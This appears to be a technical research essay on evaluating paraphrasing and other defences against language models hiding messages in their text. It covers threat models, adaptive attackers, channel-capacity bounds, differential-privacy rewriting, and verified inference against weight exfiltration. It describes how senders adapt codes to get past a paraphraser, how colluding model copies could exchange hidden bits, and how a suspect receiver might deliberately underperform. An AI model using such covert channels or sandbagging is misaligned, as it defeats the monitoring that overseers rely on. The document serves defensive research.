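After repeated failures showed how a test can mislead, some researchers on image defences wrote guidance on testing. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) start from the point that a defence works only if no attack gets past it. A tester therefore has to try to break the defence, and a failed attack counts as evidence only if the attempt was serious. They consider it a bare minimum to test against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

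They warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a worthless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy them all. Most of the advice also applies to paraphrasing, but some of it needs changing because a hidden message has to reach a receiver who can read it.

### A claim that a test could refute

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim about a defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, "paraphrasing removes hidden messages" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that no sender who knows the paraphraser and has tried a million paraphrases can get more than 0.01 bits per loan report to a decoder that knows the sender's code, as long as the reports stay as useful as honest ones. An attack has to meet these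 conditions to refute the claim, so a code that works only in poems would not refute it.

The right measure depends on the attacker's goal. If one model is sending a message to another, the tester should measure how many bits survive paraphrasing. In encoded reasoning, the model also has to use those bits, so the tester should check how much they improve its answers. A separately trained decoder may find information in the paraphrase that the model fails to use.

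Athalye and colleagues think an attacker should know at least a defence's architecture and training method, and be able to submit inputs to it. For a paraphraser, the attacker should know which model it is, what instructions it follows and how its developers trained it, and should be able to see how it rewords any text. The defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Fresh random choices for every paraphrase meet both conditions, but a fixed private list of preferred synonyms fails the second because a sender who submits enough texts can reconstruct it.

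Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see a model's internals, those who see only its output probabilities, and those who see only its finished text. Testing a paraphraser against all three kinds would show how much of its protection depends on secrecy.

The tester should give the attacker a generous budget. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence is no more robust because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000. For a model that adapts during training, the tester could start with the number of times the model's text passes through the paraphraser in the developer's own training run, then go well beyond it. The volume of text needs a separate budget, because a sender can get far more hidden information through in 10,000 reports than in one.

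### Letting each side adapt

The evaluation should let the sender adapt with the paraphraser in place, whether the claim is about codes designed by people or codes that arise in training. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that paraphrasing cut recovery over an established channel from 98.8% to 45%, while three pairs of agents that had communicated through the paraphraser from the start ended at 75–87.5%.

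A tester should cover signals in layout, wording and meaning, and report the results for each separately, because a good average could hide complete failure on one. The tester should also vary how much free choice the task allows, the length of the texts, and the difference in ability between the sender and the paraphraser. If the defender plans to change paraphrasers, the test should include some that the sender has never encountered.

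The decoder has to adapt too. The tester should train it on paraphrased texts paired with the messages originally hidden in them, then test it on new texts, messages and paraphrases. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) found that paraphrasing defeated the code it studied, but the decoder relied on exact token matches, and the paper leaves a decoder that tolerates paraphrasing to future work. The result therefore only confirms that paraphrasing changes tokens.

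A model under suspicion is a poor choice of decoder. Anwar and colleagues warn that a receiver that knows about the test may deliberately do badly, so that the text appears to contain nothing useful. Simple prompting can also fail to bring out what an honest model can do. A separate decoder that the tester trains and rewards for correct guesses avoids the first problem and reduces the second.

The defender may then retrain the paraphraser on the codes that got through, after which the sender and decoder need another chance to adapt. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar contest for systems that detect hidden messages, with results published for every round instead of a single final score. Its published figures are placeholders, so the paper offers a design but no evidence yet. In a test of paraphrasing, the side that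 adapts last should be the one that would adapt last in actual use.

### Why whole messages are the wrong score

Tramèr and colleagues found that many tests of image defences optimised a quantity that did not track the attacker's success. Counting fully recovered messages has the same fault. Zhou and May report that a paraphraser who knew the strategy raised one model's bit error rate to 35%, and that only 20% of messages, which averaged just over four bits, arrived intact. At the same error rate, a 32-bit message would arrive intact about once in a million attempts. A tester who counted only whole messages would wrongly conclude that no information gets through.

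The capacity formula gives a different answer. With p = 0.35,

C = 1 − h(0.35) = 1 − 0.934 = 0.066 bits per position

where a position is any place in the text that carries one hidden bit. Over 10,000 positions this adds up to about 659 bits, or some 80 characters of ordinary computer text. A sender can approach that figure by spreading a message across many positions.

| Share of bits flipped | Chance that a 32-bit message arrives intact | Capacity per position | Capacity of 10,000 positions |
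|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4% | 0.531 bits | 5,310 bits |
| 20% | 1 in 1,300 | 0.278 bits | 2,781 bits |
| 35% | 1 in a million | 0.066 bits | 659 bits |
| 45% | 1 in 200 million | 0.007 bits | 72 bits |
| 50% | 1 in 4 billion | 0 | 0 |

The second column assumes that errors are independent. The last two columns also assume that errors are equally common in both directions. If the hidden bits are random, other patterns of error can only raise the amount of information that gets through, because a decoder can exploit any regularity in the mistakes. But the decoder needs to know which position each guess belongs to. A paraphraser that merges or splits sentences can shift these positions, so Zhou and May count such errors separately from flipped bits.

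### Accuracy below chance

If a decoder chooses between two equally common answers and its guesses are unrelated to the correct one, it will be right half the time, even if it favours one answer. An accuracy well below 50% therefore shows that the guesses still depend on the correct answer.

The decoder was 38% accurate on one wording signal in the loan experiment. In a test of 1,000 summaries, luck typically shifts accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, so a result 12 points below the 50% expected from guessing is not due to chance. For a balanced two-way choice, guesses with an error rate of p contain at least 1 − h(p) bits about the answer, where h is the binary entropy function. The formula gives 0.042 bits per summary for an accuracy of 38%, the same as for the 62% that reversing every answer would achieve.

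The steganographic gap measures whether that information was hidden. But a tester would be wrong to conclude that the message is gone just because 38% is worse than guessing.

An accuracy of exactly 50% also doesn't prove that the message is gone. A decoder that always answers "accept" scores 50% on any balanced set of texts, even if the message is still there. The reader who didn't know the codes did roughly this for one of the layout signals in the loan experiment.

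### Bits, quality and damage together

A leakage figure is of little use without a measure of how much paraphrasing degrades the answer. Roger and Greenblatt plotted hidden bits against answer quality on the algebra problems for a range of settings of their codes. A full evaluation would plot the same kind of curve for the paraphraser, with leakage and quality loss at each setting from light rewording to heavy rewriting.

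Quality scores can miss changed facts, so content damage needs its own measure. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) keeps a paraphrase only if a judge finds it equivalent to the original and another model finds that each text entails the other. If "$11,457" becomes "more than $11,000", the original entails the paraphrase, but the paraphrase does not entail the original because the exact figure is lost. Entailment fails in the other direction if the paraphrase adds a claim. A tester should count the paraphrases that fail this check rather than drop them, unless the deployed system would also reject them.

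People should also read a sample of the text, because a sender could exploit a weakness in an automated judge of its quality. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

Each figure needs a confidence interval. The 35% error rate came from 862 hidden bits, so if the errors were independent, the true rate probably lies between about 32% and 38%. That narrow range corresponds to a wide range of capacities, from 0.041 to 0.098 bits per position, or roughly 410 to 980 bits over 10,000 positions. Bits in the same text may fail together, which would widen the range further. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) gives a method that works for any sample size and any distribution over a finite set of values.

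Detecting a small leak requires a long test. With 10,000 guesses at hidden bits, an error rate of 49% is only just distinguishable from chance and corresponds to a leak of about 3 bits in total. A million guesses can reveal a departure from chance one-tenth as large, but over a million positions that still amounts to about 3 bits. To rule out a leak of a few bits, the tester therefore needs to test about as many hidden bits as a sender could place in all the texts that the receiver might combine.

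### Checking the test itself

Carlini and colleagues recommend several simple checks for a broken attack. One is whether the measured leak falls as the attacker's resources grow. The best possible leak cannot fall, because an attacker can always ignore extra resources. If the measured leak falls by more than sampling error, the search has failed, and the lower figure is not evidence that the paraphraser works. They also suggest doubling the effort to see whether the result changes. If the leak is still rising, the tester has stopped too early.

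Other checks establish that the code and the decoder work at all:

- Without the paraphraser, almost every bit should arrive. Zhou and May ran this check on three models and found that at least 95.5% of messages did.
- If the paraphraser makes random choices, the attack should first succeed with those choices fixed.
- A new attack should succeed against a paraphraser that the tester has deliberately made weak.
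- If the tester shuffles the messages so that they no longer match the texts, the estimated leak should drop to zero.

The last check matters because some estimation methods give a positive result for pure noise. Roger and Greenblatt tried a formula based on how many bits of each message were wrong, and it gave 0.1 bits for 256 random messages that carried no information, which they attributed to overfitting.

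Carlini and colleagues advise testers of image classifiers to run several attacks and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds. This rule doesn't suit hidden messages, because a receiver usually can't tell which of several decoded messages is right, whereas an attacker who knows the classifier can see which attack worked. Two random guesses at a single bit include the correct value 75% of the time, even though they convey no information. A tester should therefore choose the best code and decoder on one set of texts and measure the leak on another.

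Carlini and colleagues want researchers to release their code and trained models, and report that the team behind the 2018 attacks spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than testing them. But testers need to take more care than usual here, because publishing hidden-message codes that survive paraphrasing could help someone use them. Ghanem proposes releasing detection tools and benchmarks but withholding the strongest attacks. For paraphrasing, the tester could publish the paraphraser and the error rates but share the codes only with other testers.

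### A minimum, never a maximum

Even a careful experiment gives only a lower bound on how much hidden information can survive paraphrasing, because a better code or decoder might get more through. A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so its upper end does not limit what an untried attack could achieve. A proof such as the one in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) can set an upper limit, but only for a paraphraser that meets its assumptions.

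Random testing is especially likely to miss rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion cases, so a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. A sender who searches for such cases may find them much sooner.

Even the lower bound is hard to establish if nobody knows what the message is. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound that assumes nothing about the data can grow only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each extra bit multiplies the number of samples required. The proof works by showing that high entropy is hard to establish. Testers who plant random messages avoid this difficulty because they know the messages' entropy in advance and can count errors bit by bit. An auditor who suspects that a model has developed its own code has neither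 a known entropy nor a known message to check against.

### What existing studies covered

The table compares four experiments with these requirements.

| Experiment | Sender adapted to the paraphraser? | Decoder trained on paraphrases? | Signals | Defender | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger and Greenblatt | No, only to a suspicion filter | No | Mostly wording and invented details | Fixed instructions | Estimated bits, answer quality |
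| Anwar and colleagues, loan summaries | No | No | Layout, wording and meaning | Fixed instructions, mild or aggressive | Accuracy, steganographic gap, content damage |
| Anwar and colleagues, coin flips | No | No | Code words | Trained against a frozen model | Steganographic gap, preserved answers |
| Zhou and May | No | No | Keywords and patterns of reasoning | Fixed instructions, with or without knowledge of the strategy | Bit errors, whole messages, answer accuracy |

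Together, these experiments cover many of the parts of a convincing evaluation, including signals in all three places, a trained defender, a check without paraphrasing and measures of both bits and damage. Zhou and May did not calculate a capacity or test whether an observer would notice the signal, and they tried the informed paraphraser on only one pattern of reasoning and one set of questions.

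Adaptation by the sender has had less attention. The main examples are the watermark that Xu and colleagues trained and the experiments by Mathew and colleagues that Schulz cites. None of these studies let the sender and the defender retrain in response to each other over several rounds. None of them tested an adapted sender and decoder with signals in all three places and reported the remaining bits alongside quality and content damage.

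### What would count for and against paraphrasing

Suppose a tester trains senders and decoders to communicate through a paraphraser, then tests them on a million bits hidden in the wording of loan reports. Without paraphrasing, the decoders recover 99% of the bits. With it, their error rate is indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance, even after the tester doubles the attackers' effort twice. The paraphraser damages 1% of the reports. This would be strong evidence that the paraphraser removes signals that attackers of that strength hide in the wording of such reports. The evidence would be stronger if independent teams using their own methods also failed to get messages through.

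A faithful paraphrase keeps signals carried by the text's meaning, so if those signals also disappear, the paraphraser has probably changed the content or the decoder doesn't work. A damage rate of 1% would suggest that the decoder is at fault.

Several results would count against the defence. If the leak rises from 0.02 to 0.04 to 0.07 bits per position as the attackers' effort doubles, the test has not reached the maximum leak, and the 0.02 figure applies only to a weak attacker. If a fixed decoder is right 50% of the time but a retrained one is right 70% of the time, the paraphraser has disguised the signal without removing it, leaving at least 0.119 bits per position. If the leak disappears only at settings that damage 15% of the reports, the defence works, but many users could not accept that much damage.

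Whether a given leak is tolerable depends on the use. At 0.066 bits per position, encoding an 8-bit intermediate result takes at least 121 positions. The science solutions in Zhou and May's test had only four or five positions each, so this leak could not support much encoded reasoning within one solution. If two copies of a model exchanged 2,300 such solutions, they would have about 10,000 positions, enough for the 659 bits calculated above.

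## Can any defence guarantee a limit on the number of hidden bits?

Experiments can give only a lower bound on how many hidden bits get past a paraphraser. A guarantee requires a property of the defence that holds for any code the sender uses, just as the certificate in randomized smoothing holds for every small change to an image. Such properties exist, but most limit the honest content of a text as much as the hidden message.

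### A fixed list of possible outputs

The simplest ceiling comes from counting. Suppose a defender lets only K different outputs reach the receiver and replaces anything else with one of them. If M is the message and Y the output, then

I(M; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ K

An output chosen from K options can carry at most log₂ K bits, so the receiver can't learn more than that about the message. This limit holds for any sender, even one who knows the defence, has unlimited computing power and shares a secret key with the receiver.

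For example, a loan summary could be a form with five fields and four permitted values for each. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to fill it in, so each summary carries at most 10 bits. If a trusted program fills in four of the fields directly from the application, the model chooses only the fifth and the limit drops to 2 bits. The limit applies to each form separately, so a thousand forms with one free field could still carry 2,000 bits.

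Free text also has a limit of this kind, but it is very high. With a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂ 100,277 = 16.61 bits, so 100 tokens can carry up to 1,661 bits.

Lossless compression doesn't lower the limit on hidden bits, because the receiver can undo it. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compress chatbot answers, giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. This reduced the answers to 18% of the size they would have if every token were equally likely, and to 9% after the researchers adapted the model to each topic.

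A defender can still use a lossless compressor to cap the number of hidden bits, by blocking every text whose compressed form is longer than L bits. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) strings of at most L bits, so a code can carry at most L + 1 bits, even if the receiver notices when a text is blocked. At a ratio of 9%, 100 tokens compress to roughly 150 bits on average. A cap of 200 bits on texts of this length would let much ordinary text through and guarantee that no code carries more than 201 bits, though that is still a lot for hidden messages. Rinberg and colleagues have a similar cap in mind for data centres, where it would limit how fast a thief could smuggle out a model's weights.

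### Ten yes-or-no answers

A defender can lower the limit on hidden bits much further by having a trusted model write all the text and letting the stronger model send only a few bits. Rinberg and colleagues tested this with two Anthropic models, the small Claude Haiku and the large Claude Opus. Haiku attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether it has applied a tax rate to the right items. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Opus's ten answers can carry at most 10 hidden bits per problem.

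To find out how much the answers contributed, the researchers also had Haiku answer its own questions. The table shows the share of problems Haiku solved after revision, among those it first got wrong and a larger model got right.

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Competition algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
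| Competition geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. The highest figure, 72%, comes from only twelve problems. The researchers showed Opus the correct solutions while it answered, so the results show what ten bits can convey from a well-informed source, not what Opus would have achieved alone. Asking a hundred questions instead of ten brought only small, inconsistent gains.

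Performance on the Python programs rose to 51.5% when Opus wrote the questions as well. But a defence couldn't use that version, because the questions are free text and Opus could hide a message in them.

This does guarantee a limit, but it loses most of the stronger model's advantage. It also suits only some tasks. A small model that can't work out the fifth decimal place of a square root may be unable to generate the right questions, and Rinberg and colleagues expect different results on open-ended work such as advice or creative writing, which has no clear standard for a correct answer.

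### Summaries and standard forms

A summary keeps more of the stronger model's work than ten answers do. Rinberg and colleagues asked Opus to rewrite its solutions to competition problems as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the answer. The rewrites were about a quarter as long, but their compressed size only halved, from 7.3% to 3.9% of the original's uncompressed size. Opus had mainly removed predictable phrases such as "Step 1:" and "Therefore", which carry little information, so each remaining character held about twice as much information as before.

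A defender who judges a summary by its length will therefore overestimate how much room for hidden messages summarising removes. A sender can also choose wording that compresses badly, so the average compressed size does not limit how many bits a single summary can hide. To guarantee a limit, the defender has to enforce a size cap on every summary. A trusted model also has to write the summaries, as with paraphrasing.

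It is uncertain how much summarising reduces accuracy. When the researchers generated several solutions and kept the one that compressed best, accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of a random pick. This shows that choosing a compact solution does little harm to accuracy, but the test didn't compare summaries with full solutions. The researchers did not measure clarity or completeness, and they warn that selecting for compressibility may favour terse or formulaic text. Summaries may also be harder to follow, because the phrases they drop first are often the ones that help a person follow an argument.

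The most relevant evidence on reasoning in a standard form is Roger's distillation test, in which a copy trained on mathematical reasoning rewritten in a standard style did almost as well as one trained on the originals. But those paraphrases were free text, with no fixed list of permitted forms. A strict format would also have to let the model continue from its own standardised steps, which is harder than letting a reader check a finished solution.

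### Random rewriting

A defender can also leave the number of outputs unlimited and make the rewriting so random that different originals often lead to the same paraphrase. If the rewriter turns the original X into the paraphrase Y, then

I(M; Y) ≤ η · I(M; X)

where η, the contraction coefficient, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the rewriter. At η = 0.1, at most a tenth of the hidden information survives, whatever the code.

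Mutual information is the average difference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the texts a sender writes for one particular message and the texts it writes overall. The coefficient η is the largest fraction of such a difference that can remain after rewriting. A related coefficient, introduced by the mathematician Roland Dobrushin, is easier to picture. It measures how little the possible paraphrases of two originals can overlap. *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation* (2018) explains that if the paraphrases of every pair of originals overlap by at least some fixed amount, the rewriter always destroys a share of the information.

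For a channel that flips a binary signal with probability p, η = (1 − 2p)². If p = 0.1, η is 0.64, so at most 0.64 bits of a one-bit message survive. The channel's exact capacity is 0.53 bits.

The first of two problems with applying this to text is that the sender can repeat bits. At the same error rate, a sender who writes a bit three times gets at least 0.82 bits through by majority vote. This exceeds 0.64, so the coefficient for one position does not limit how much gets through in a whole text. The coefficient for a whole text approaches 1 as the text gets longer.

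The other problem is that a message can be hidden in a text's meaning. Two texts with different meanings have no faithful paraphrases in common, so η is exactly 1. Contraction can therefore limit only the part of the message that is in the wording.

A defender also can't establish η by testing, because it depends on the worst pair among all possible texts. The rewriter's design has to guarantee the overlap.

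### The privacy guarantee

Research on privacy offers a way to build in that overlap. Under local differential privacy, a person's data passes through a random procedure before anyone else sees it. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) describes the requirement as follows: any two possible inputs must lead to similar distributions of outputs. Formally, for all originals x and x′ and every output y,

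P(y | x) ≤ e^ε · P(y | x′)

A small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 0.1, no output is more than about 10% likelier under one original than under another.

A ceiling on hidden bits follows in two steps. The overall probability P(y) is an average of P(y | x′) over all originals, so it is at least e^(−ε) · P(y | x). The ratio P(y | x)/P(y) is therefore never more than e^ε. Mutual information is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, which gives

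I(M; Y) ≤ I(X; Y) ≤ ε · log₂ e ≈ 1.44 ε

The same guarantee also limits the contraction coefficient. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) cites a proof that

η ≤ ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²

Both limits apply at once. The table shows them for several values of ε, taken over a whole text.

| ε for the whole text | Largest share of a message that can survive | Largest number of bits in total |
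|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 21% | 1.44 |
| 2.2 | 64% | 3.17 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 1,443 |

At ε = 0.1 the guarantee is strong, but it limits everything the paraphrase conveys about the original, including legitimate content. Telling apart 1,024 equally likely reports takes 10 bits of content, which requires ε of at least 6.9. At that value, up to 99.6% of a one-bit secret can survive, so a rewriter that passes even ten bits of legitimate content gives almost no guarantee against a short hidden message.

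### Applying it to paraphrases

In *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023) built DP-Prompt, a paraphraser with this kind of guarantee. They wanted to hide who had written a text, since authors can often be identified by their style. Style is much like a hidden signal in the wording, except that it is unintentional.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. DP-Prompt first clips the scores to a fixed range from b₁ to b₂. It then divides them by a number T, the temperature, and picks a token at random from the whole vocabulary. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. For a paraphrase of n tokens, Utpala and colleagues prove that

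ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T

The factor of 2 is there because changing the original can both raise a token's own score by up to b₂ − b₁ and lower the scores of all the other tokens by as much. Each of these effects changes the token's probability by a factor of at most e^((b₂ − b₁)/T). The factors for successive tokens multiply, so their exponents add. *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box* (2024) gives the same value for a single token.

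With a score range of 5, a temperature of 1 and 100 tokens, ε = 2 × 100 × 5 = 1,000. The ceiling is then 1,000 × 1.44, or about 1,443 bits, only 13% below the 1,661 bits that 100 tokens can carry without a paraphraser. This is far above the 521 and 783 bits of entropy that Roger and Greenblatt measured in whole answers, so the guarantee places no useful limit on what an ordinary answer can hide.

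Comparing this rewriter with one that picks every token with equal probability halves the general formula's ceiling to 721 bits, because no token can be more than e⁵ times as likely as under a uniform choice. The defender could get a lower ceiling without any randomness by capping the compressed length at 200 bits.

These settings also would not produce readable text. If the model gives one token the highest permitted score and all 100,276 others the lowest, it still picks the favoured token only about once in 680 tries. A wider range of scores fixes this but weakens the guarantee. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) clips its model's scores to a range 103 wide. At a temperature of 1, that width alone would give a ceiling of 297 bits per token, nearly eighteen times what a token can hold.

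The same paper then rescales the scores to a range of 1 and uses temperatures from 1.25 to 1.75, so that ε is between 1.14 and 1.6 per token. This gives a limit of 165–231 bits per 100 tokens, which is no longer vacuous. But if the sampler draws from the whole vocabulary, as the formula assumes, the most likely token is at most 2.2 times as likely as the least likely one, so the paraphrase would be close to a random string of words.

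### What the noise does to the text

Utpala and colleagues measured how well programs could identify the author of a paraphrased film review, out of ten candidates, and whether the review was positive or negative. The programs had learned from paraphrased reviews, so they were adaptive attackers. The table gives results for Flan-T5, an open 3-billion-parameter model, with clipped scores. The F1 score combines two kinds of error and is 1 for perfect performance. Guessing would score roughly 0.1 for the author and 0.5 for the opinion.

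| Temperature | Identifying the author | Identifying the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 1.75 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

Once a review has lost almost all of its author's style, it has also lost almost all of the opinion it was meant to express. A program trained on unaltered reviews did even worse at recognising the opinion, with its score falling from 0.74 to 0.38.

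ChatGPT gave much better results. At a temperature of 1.5, its paraphrases preserved the opinion perfectly and made authors harder to identify. But ChatGPT does not expose its scores, so nobody could clip them. Utpala and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because a computer can represent only a limited range of scores. That is true, but that range can be enormous, and ε grows in proportion to it.

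The gap between attackers was also large. Paraphrasing film reviews with ChatGPT reduced author identification by 54% when attackers who read the full text had learned only from unaltered reviews, but by just 10% when they had learned from paraphrased ones. The formal guarantee covers every attacker, so this difference was not supposed to matter, but in practice the protection depended on the attacker not having adapted.

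Many text generators avoid gibberish by choosing only among the 40 or so most likely tokens. When Flan-T5 did this at a temperature of 1.75, classifiers trained on unaltered reviews scored 0.67 instead of 0.40 at recognising the opinion. But this restriction removes the guarantee, because every excluded token has probability zero. If a token can appear for one original and not for another, no finite ε can bound the difference.

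Later work found the same conflict. *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) reports that rewriting text under local differential privacy works reasonably only when ε is very high. The paper's method works at lower values because it offers a weaker guarantee, making a text hard to distinguish only from others in its neighbourhood rather than from every possible text. A similar guarantee for hidden messages would limit signals in small variations of a text, but a sender could still signal by choosing the neighbourhood.

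In one example from *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026), the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 4.07 at ε = 2,500 to 1.60 at 1,000 and 0.41 at 250, and quality differed accordingly. Even at the noisiest of these settings, the upper limit on hidden bits is 361.

*On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) argues that guarantees this weak achieve differential privacy only "in name". In its tests, a rewriting method without any guarantee protected privacy almost as well and kept the text more coherent. A paraphraser may likewise let through far fewer hidden bits than its provable upper bound allows, but the evidence for that comes from experiments, with all their limitations, rather than from the theorem.

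### Capacity under an active warden

Wang and Moulin (2007), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, derive exactly how much a sender can hide from a warden who both inspects and alters messages. They require messages with hidden content to have the same probability distribution as innocent ones, so that even a warden with unlimited computing power cannot tell that anything is hidden.

In their model, the sender receives an innocent sequence of symbols S, called the covertext, and changes it into X. The average change per symbol must stay below D₁. The warden turns X into Y with an average change below D₂. The receiver sees only Y, but shares a secret key with the sender. The capacity per symbol is

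C = max over senders of min over wardens of [ I(U; Y) − I(U; S) ]

where U is the codeword that stands for the message. The first term is what the receiver learns about the codeword from the altered text. The second is what the sender gives up by having to fit the codeword to a covertext that someone else chose.

Suppose the covertext is a series of fair coin flips, of which the sender may change 40% and the warden 20%. The capacity is h(0.4) − h(0.2) = 0.971 − 0.722, or about 0.25 bits per flip, where h is again the binary entropy function. As with Shannon's capacity, no code can reliably exceed this rate, so it gives the defender an upper limit on the hidden bits per flip.

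A language model is in a stronger position than this sender because it writes the whole text. Wang and Moulin cover that case. The covertext then plays no role, and the capacity is the information that survives the most damaging change the warden may make. In the coin example, the capacity rises to 1 − h(0.2) = 0.28 bits per flip. If the warden may change nothing, it equals the full entropy of the covertext. Wang and Moulin considered this much freedom unrealistic, partly because the sender often can't choose the covertext. They also considered the complicated distributions of innocent material impractical to sample from, but language models sample from such distributions every time they write.

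The theorem doesn't give a defender a limit on the number of hidden bits in text, because it assumes that every symbol is drawn independently from one known distribution. Each word in a text depends on the words before it and on the request. Wang and Moulin suggest treating blocks of data as the symbols and expect that their framework can be extended to dependent symbols, but the defender would still need to know the distribution.

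For a suspect model, it isn't clear what that distribution should be. If the model learned during training to hide information, its normal output already contains the hidden signals, so using that output as the baseline won't reveal them. The defender needs to know what an equally capable model that hides nothing would have written.

The limits on distortion cause a different problem, because the theory measures distortion by comparing the original and altered sequences symbol by symbol and adding up the differences. A paraphraser merges and reorders sentences, so most words have no counterpart to compare with. The sum also fails to measure changes in meaning, because a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word.

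Finally, capacity measures how many bits per symbol a sender can convey reliably over very long sequences, so it may not limit a short message that arrives with some errors.

Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, dropped the assumption of independent symbols and allowed any kind of detector. In their model, capacity depends on both the detector and the noise. In one of their examples, a detector rejects any string of zeros and ones in which more than half are ones. Of the 16 strings of length four, 11 pass. With no noise, the detector limits a sender who must never be caught only by ruling out the other five strings, so the sender can convey log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits instead of 4.

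A detector that examines only the text can't reduce the limit very far. A theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn shows that if standard cryptography is secure, then for any efficient detector there is a code whose texts it flags almost no more often than innocent ones. The code can carry nearly as many bits as the innocent texts have min-entropy, a cautious version of entropy based on the most likely text. The code may take an impractical amount of computation, but because it exists, no efficient detector can guarantee a much lower limit. To guarantee one, the defender has to know more about how the text was produced.

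### Checking how each token was chosen

The program that runs a language model calculates the model's seemingly random choices from a starting number called the seed. Anyone with the same model, request and seed can therefore repeat the calculation and should get the same text, which leaves a sender almost no choices in which to hide a message.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used this to limit what a compromised server can hide in a model's answers. The attacker they consider controls the server and smuggles out the model's weights a few bits at a time by altering the text sent to users. A separate, trusted computer reruns a random sample of the requests and checks every token.

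The check can't insist on an exact match. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, so an honest rerun sometimes produces a different token. The verifier therefore estimates, for each position t, how likely each token was given the seed and these small errors. It accepts a set of plausible tokens, Aₜ. A server that wants to avoid detection must choose from that set, so it can hide at most

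Σₜ log₂ |Aₜ|

bits in the text, where |Aₜ| is the number of accepted tokens. In the experiments, only about 2% of positions left any real choice. If each of those allows two tokens, a text of 100 tokens has two such positions and can carry 2 bits. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as a simplification, because an attacker might find requests that produce more of these positions.

They tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 requests from real users and answers of up to 500 tokens. The verifier wrongly rated about one in a thousand honest tokens as highly suspicious, so they added a second check on whether the token was among the model's most likely choices. For the largest model, the method limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the server could otherwise have sent, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of honest tokens. At that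 limit, 100 tokens could carry about 8 hidden bits instead of 1,661, and stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

This is by far the lowest ceiling for any defence that leaves the model's text unchanged. It relies on a trusted verifier, trustworthy records of every request, answer and seed, and a sample the attacker can't predict. The analysis also assumes that the seed is drawn at random. A server that could try 1,024 seeds and choose which answer to send would gain 10 hidden bits, and every token would still pass the check.

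The method's main gap is that it places no limit on what the model itself hides. It verifies that the text came from the model, which rules out tampering by whoever runs the model, but Rinberg and colleagues exclude cases where leaking information is the model's own intended behaviour. If a model has learned to reveal an applicant's nationality through its choice of words, the trusted copy chooses the same words when given the same application and seed, so the text passes verification with the hidden message intact.

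The guarantees for random rewriting hold only if the paraphraser samples as described. A defender could test this by rerunning the paraphraser with the recorded seed.

*Hand and Brain* (Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence against messages that a model hides in its own choices. On a task where the researchers knew the code, the defence reduced measured capacity from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision. This is encouraging, but it does not guarantee a limit, because the figure applies to that code and a sender might use another that depends on different choices. Even at 0.08 bits per decision, 10,000 decisions could carry 800 bits.

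### Length, timing and very short messages

Any limit based on counting must include everything the receiver can observe, not just the words. Suppose a defender reduces each report to one of 1,024 forms but lets the sender choose among 16 lengths, for example by adding blank lines, and 8 distinguishable arrival times. The receiver can then distinguish 1,024 × 16 × 8 outcomes, which raises the limit from 10 bits to 17.

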